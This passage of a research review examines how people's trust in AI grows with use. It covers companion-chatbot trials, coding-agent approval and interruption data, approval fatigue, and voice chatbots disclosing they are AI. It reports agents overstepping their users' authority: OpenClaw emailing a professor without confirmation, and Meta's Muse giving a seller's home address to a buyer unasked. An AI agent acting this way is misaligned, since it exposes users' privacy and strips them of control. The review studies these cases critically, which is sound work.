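People in the four-week trial nevertheless became sadder about their conversations ending. Their sadness ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. They may have grown more attached to it, or the approaching end may have revealed an existing attachment.

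Someone can miss a chatbot and still refuse to follow its advice, so attachment doesn't show trust. The trial's measure of self-reported reliance is closer to trust, because it covered acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Relationship-seeking models raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The topic mattered more. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7.2 points higher than those who discussed politics, and in the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. But the reliance questions suit personal problems better, since someone who debates tax policy with an AI gets less advice to act on.

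In the study of companion users, people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the generic chatbot on every measure. They may have carried their views of one AI over to another, or the link may partly reflect differences in their general attitudes, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. The table shows how many points lower they rated the generic chatbot than their own companion.

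| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Friend-like bond | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Depth of what they disclosed | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that from the third week, people began to see the chatbot more as they saw their own companions. But on most of the measures behind this conclusion, ratings mainly recovered from a drop in the second week. People's bond with the chatbot was no closer to their bond with their own companion in week 4 than in week 1, and the chatbot seemed less intelligent relative to that companion than it had at first. Only the depth of disclosure moved clearly closer to what people shared with their own companion.

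The drop is hard to explain. Novelty may have worn off, but the chatbot also began to draw on earlier conversations in the second week. Some of the later recovery may have occurred because people who disliked the chatbot left the study, since 26 people dropped out during the four weeks.

The researchers also predict that, on most of the measures that converged, people would rate the two chatbots the same after two to four more conversations. They base this on a quadratic curve fitted to the weekly ratings. Once such a curve has turned upwards, it keeps rising ever more steeply, so the prediction that the ratings will eventually meet follows from the choice of curve.

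### Whether effects outlast the treatment

None of the studies described here took a treatment away after weeks of use and then measured trust again. The sycophancy experiment, for example, ended with a final survey, so it cannot show whether people still turned to an AI for advice a month after they stopped talking to one that agreed with them.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people talked to an AI once and most returned a month later. By then, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking model wanted future AI companionship about as much as those who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was 1.3 points out of 100 and not significant, compared with 5.8 points after four weeks of regular conversation. One conversation therefore had no detectable effect a month later, but it may never have had one, so this does not show that an effect faded.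 Wanting AI companionship is also different from trusting an AI.

It also matters whether protective measures keep working over time. Smith and colleagues found that warnings made people trust a manipulative agent much less, but they measured this on the same day. De Jong notes that people tend to stop paying attention to alerts they see repeatedly. People may also come to depend on repeated prompts to think critically, and stop checking once the prompts disappear. To test this, researchers could show warnings for a month, remove them and then see whether people still checked the AI's answers.

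None of these studies ran a trust game more than once or tracked over time how far people moved towards an AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues did test reliance, but only once, after the fifth session, so the result does not show whether it had grown. They told participants that a bonus depended partly on suggesting plausible new uses for a household object, and an AI offered some ideas that were impossible. Personalisation made no significant difference to how many of the impossible ideas participants accepted.

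A daily count tracked how often people revealed something personal in their messages. The count rose over time, and it rose faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Yet people who used that chatbot did not describe their conversations as any more intimate than the others did. Telling a chatbot about a failing marriage makes a person vulnerable to whoever can read the message, so these counts are arguably closer to a measure of trust than a rating of closeness is. People may also say more to a chatbot that remembers them simply because it asks about what they said the day before.

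The trial of relationship-seeking models used a different behavioural test. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. In the separate trial with a single conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which corresponds to about 28% of people. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so longer exposure may not explain the difference. Saying goodbye may also be ordinary politeness, and the only risk is a little lost time.

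The housing search study by Tolmeijer and colleagues remains the better example of repeated behaviour when people have something to gain or lose, though it lasted only four days.

### Learning, habit or attachment

Trust may grow with use because people learn how well the AI performs, because they keep using it out of habit without thinking much about whether it deserves their trust, or because they become attached to it, whether or not it is useful. The experiments provide some evidence of attachment and do not rule out learning, but they reveal little about habit.

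People may have rated the chatbot as more competent after five days because they had learned about it by using it. The earliest experiences should change beliefs most, which might also explain why helpfulness ratings did not keep rising in longer studies. However, people rarely find out overnight whether advice about a relationship was good, so they could learn that the chatbot stayed polite and made sense, but had little evidence that following its suggestions would help.

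People's growing feeling of being understood is harder to explain by what they learned about the AI's abilities. In the sycophancy experiment, the AI kept no record of earlier conversations, so it had no more information about a person in the twelfth session than in the first. People may have learned to explain their problems to it better, or they may have grown fond of it. Fondness is somewhat more likely, because helpfulness did not rise along with the feeling of being understood.

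Kirk and colleagues present the clearest case for attachment. They found that 23% of people came to like the AI less but to feel sadder when conversations ended, which they describe as a sign of dependency. That figure alone does not show that a distinct group was becoming dependent. Among all participants, 41% came to like the AI less and 68% became sadder, so 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated. The observed 23% is lower, which means that liking and sadness tended to move together.

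People were more likely to become attached to the AI while enjoying it less if they used a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, by about one extra person in every 23. The difference was one extra person in every 11 between those who used a relationship-seeking model and discussed personal matters and those who did neither. Because the researchers assigned models and topics at random, these differences are better evidence that warm AI can cause this pattern.

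Habit is hard to observe in these experiments because the researchers decided when people would talk to the AI, so participants had little chance to develop or abandon a routine of their own. The German surveys recorded a large rise in daily use, but the group of respondents changed, and the surveys did not measure how deliberately people used AI.

A stronger test would be to make the AI less accurate halfway through a months-long study without telling participants. If their trust came from learning, they should trust and rely on the AI less once they had seen enough errors. If they were acting from habit, their stated trust might fall while they went on using it as before. If they were attached to the AI, they might notice the errors, rate it as less competent and still want to keep talking to it.

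## How people supervise AI agents in everyday use

In most studies that follow people over time, researchers decide when participants use the AI and what for, whereas records of everyday use show what people choose to do. When an agent can run commands, send messages or spend money, its users decide how much it may do without asking. How much they allow can serve as a behavioural measure of trust, because users face the consequences if the agent does something harmful. The measure is imperfect, since delegation experiments show that people also hand over control for other reasons.

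### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users let Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edit files and run commands on their computers without asking permission. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

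Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%.

The rates of advance approval and interruption can rise together because people who approve each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while people who have approved everything in advance have to interrupt the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

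This switch alone would explain the numbers only if interruptions were far more common under automatic approval. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of turns, interruptions rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else, such as harder tasks, probably contributed.

Longer turns may also help explain why experienced users interrupt more often per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one instruction typically led to about 5 actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed an expert. If turns also lengthen by a similar amount with experience of the product, experienced users would interrupt less often per action, about once per 133 actions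 compared with once per 100 for new users.

Users may interrupt an agent without having lost confidence in it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in another 7%, they had received enough help to continue on their own.

### Whether more approval means more trust

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But automatic approval could also have risen because distrustful users left, tasks changed, models improved or people grew tired of approving.

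Only people who keep using the product reach 750 sessions. As with dropout in the studies over weeks, this selection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically doubles from 20% to 40%.

The most experienced users may also have differed from other people from the start, because they used the product so heavily. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. There is some evidence that less capable users give up sooner. Apparent novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else, although people who abandon a session may keep using the product.

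Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. More ambitious tasks often have more steps, so approving each step becomes impractical. In data from Anthropic's service for developers who build their own agents, humans were involved in 87% of the actions on very simple tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

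The models also improved over these months. Someone who approves more because the agent makes fewer mistakes may be responding sensibly to a better product, and might not have come to trust the old one. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the longest turns among all users grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 without jumping when new models came out, so better models are probably not the only reason people gave the agent more freedom.

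Approving every step is also tedious. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

The same article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it followed 50 or more other requests. Testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline looks like fatigue, though growing trust could also have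 contributed, since 50 harmless requests are evidence that the agent is safe.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% had become less careful with requests over time, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. One interviewee said of a stream of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than trust.

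Average approval rates by experience cannot separate these explanations. The table shows what other evidence could.

| Main cause of the rise | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Growing trust | The same people approve more over time, even on similar tasks with an unchanged model, and less after a costly mistake |
| Distrustful users leaving | People who stay approved just as much at the start |
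| Changing tasks | Approval does not rise within any one kind of task |
| Better models | Approval rises after a new release, even among people with equal experience |
| Tedium | Approval rises less among people randomly assigned to receive fewer requests, and people check more carefully after a break |

Companies that run agents already have much of this information. To use it, they would have to follow individuals from their first session and include people who stopped using the agents. They would also need an experiment to test for tedium.

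Later usage figures will be harder to interpret because on 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Users who stay in auto mode may only be accepting the default, so a switch back to manual approval would be more informative.

### What approval counts miss

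Developers do more to supervise agents than approve their actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they begin supervising when they configure an agent and plan its work, and later check the results. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about half of respondents set limits in advance, and about half checked the result afterward. Most (82.2%) were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone who approves everything in such an environment may trust its safeguards more than the agent itself.

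People who carefully check an agent's finished work may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about their coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant. An agent can read a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code is no substitute for checking such actions.

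Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may also discover more problems, so the difference does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

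### What students regretted letting an agent do

Usage records rarely show whether people later wish they had kept more control. An experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, in which 20 students used the agent OpenClaw, provides some evidence on this. The researchers chose five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and whether the outcome could be undone. The last three columns of the table show average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

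| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Email a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

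Students had to use the agent for every task, so the ratings show what they wanted to control but don't show which tasks they would have chosen to delegate. All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking for confirmation, and 18 wanted to see it before it went out. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had created a file without telling them.

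Pochampally and colleagues call such objections "delegation regret" and think people feel it even when the agent does the job well. The evidence for that is weaker, because students also rated the email as the least successful task, so some of their lower trust may have come from the quality of the result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email was also the first time they saw OpenClaw do something that affected another person. They might object less after seeing it send several good emails.

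In their survey, Wu and colleagues found that the type of work mattered much less. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. The two studies are compatible because the developers' activities, such as testing and documentation, were all part of making software, and none was much like sending an email to a professor. Most of the remaining variation could also come from developers making different exceptions, which would cancel out in the averages.

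### Personal agents with email and money

Personal agents can now do the kind of thing the students objected to, using people's real accounts. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Muse agreed a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying he was there.

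Agents have spread quickly despite such risks. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites monitoring data in which Muse had accessed company data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks, even though a security flaw had become public. OpenAI's Dots reached 18% of companies in two weeks. These figures don't measure how many employees used the agents, checked their actions or kept using them.

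By contrast, 58.9% of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The results may differ because the two groups are different people. The practitioners may also have been thinking of coding agents, which have less need for access to email than agents whose job is to answer it.

### When a caller says it is an AI

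Agents also deal with people who did not choose to use them, like the buyer of the keyboard. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested how such people respond when they learn they are talking to a machine. Their field experiment randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on the Chinese truck-sharing platform YunYou Freight to receive calls from different versions of a voice chatbot that offered them loads. Some versions began by saying they were an AI, while the others introduced themselves only as the dispatcher.

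Disclosure cut the response rate by 11 percentage points, from roughly 85% to 74%. But it did not significantly change the share of drivers who seemed interested in taking the load (an estimated +0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 3). The drivers put off by the disclosure may mostly have been those who would have turned the load down anyway. They may also have mistaken the call for spam, so the lower response rate is only weak evidence of distrust.

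Adding hesitations and interjections such as "um" raised drivers' response rate by 7 points when the chatbot did not disclose that it was AI. When the humanlike chatbot did disclose it, drivers' interest in the load was similar, but their response rate was about 5.5 points lower. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, a 2023 summary from the business school where Xu works, describes the outcomes as similar, which fits the result for interest but not for response rate. In the six-country experiment with text chatbots, a humanlike manner did not change how much money people sent. A driver gives up much less by staying on the phone than a person does by sending money to a stranger, which may be why a small change in manner was enough to affect the drivers.

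Xu and colleagues compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the platform adopted the humanlike speech. The response rate rose by 6.8 points, and interest in the loads rose by 12.4 points. This suggests that the benefit lasted beyond the experiment, but no group kept getting the old calls, so better loads or a busier season could also explain the increases.
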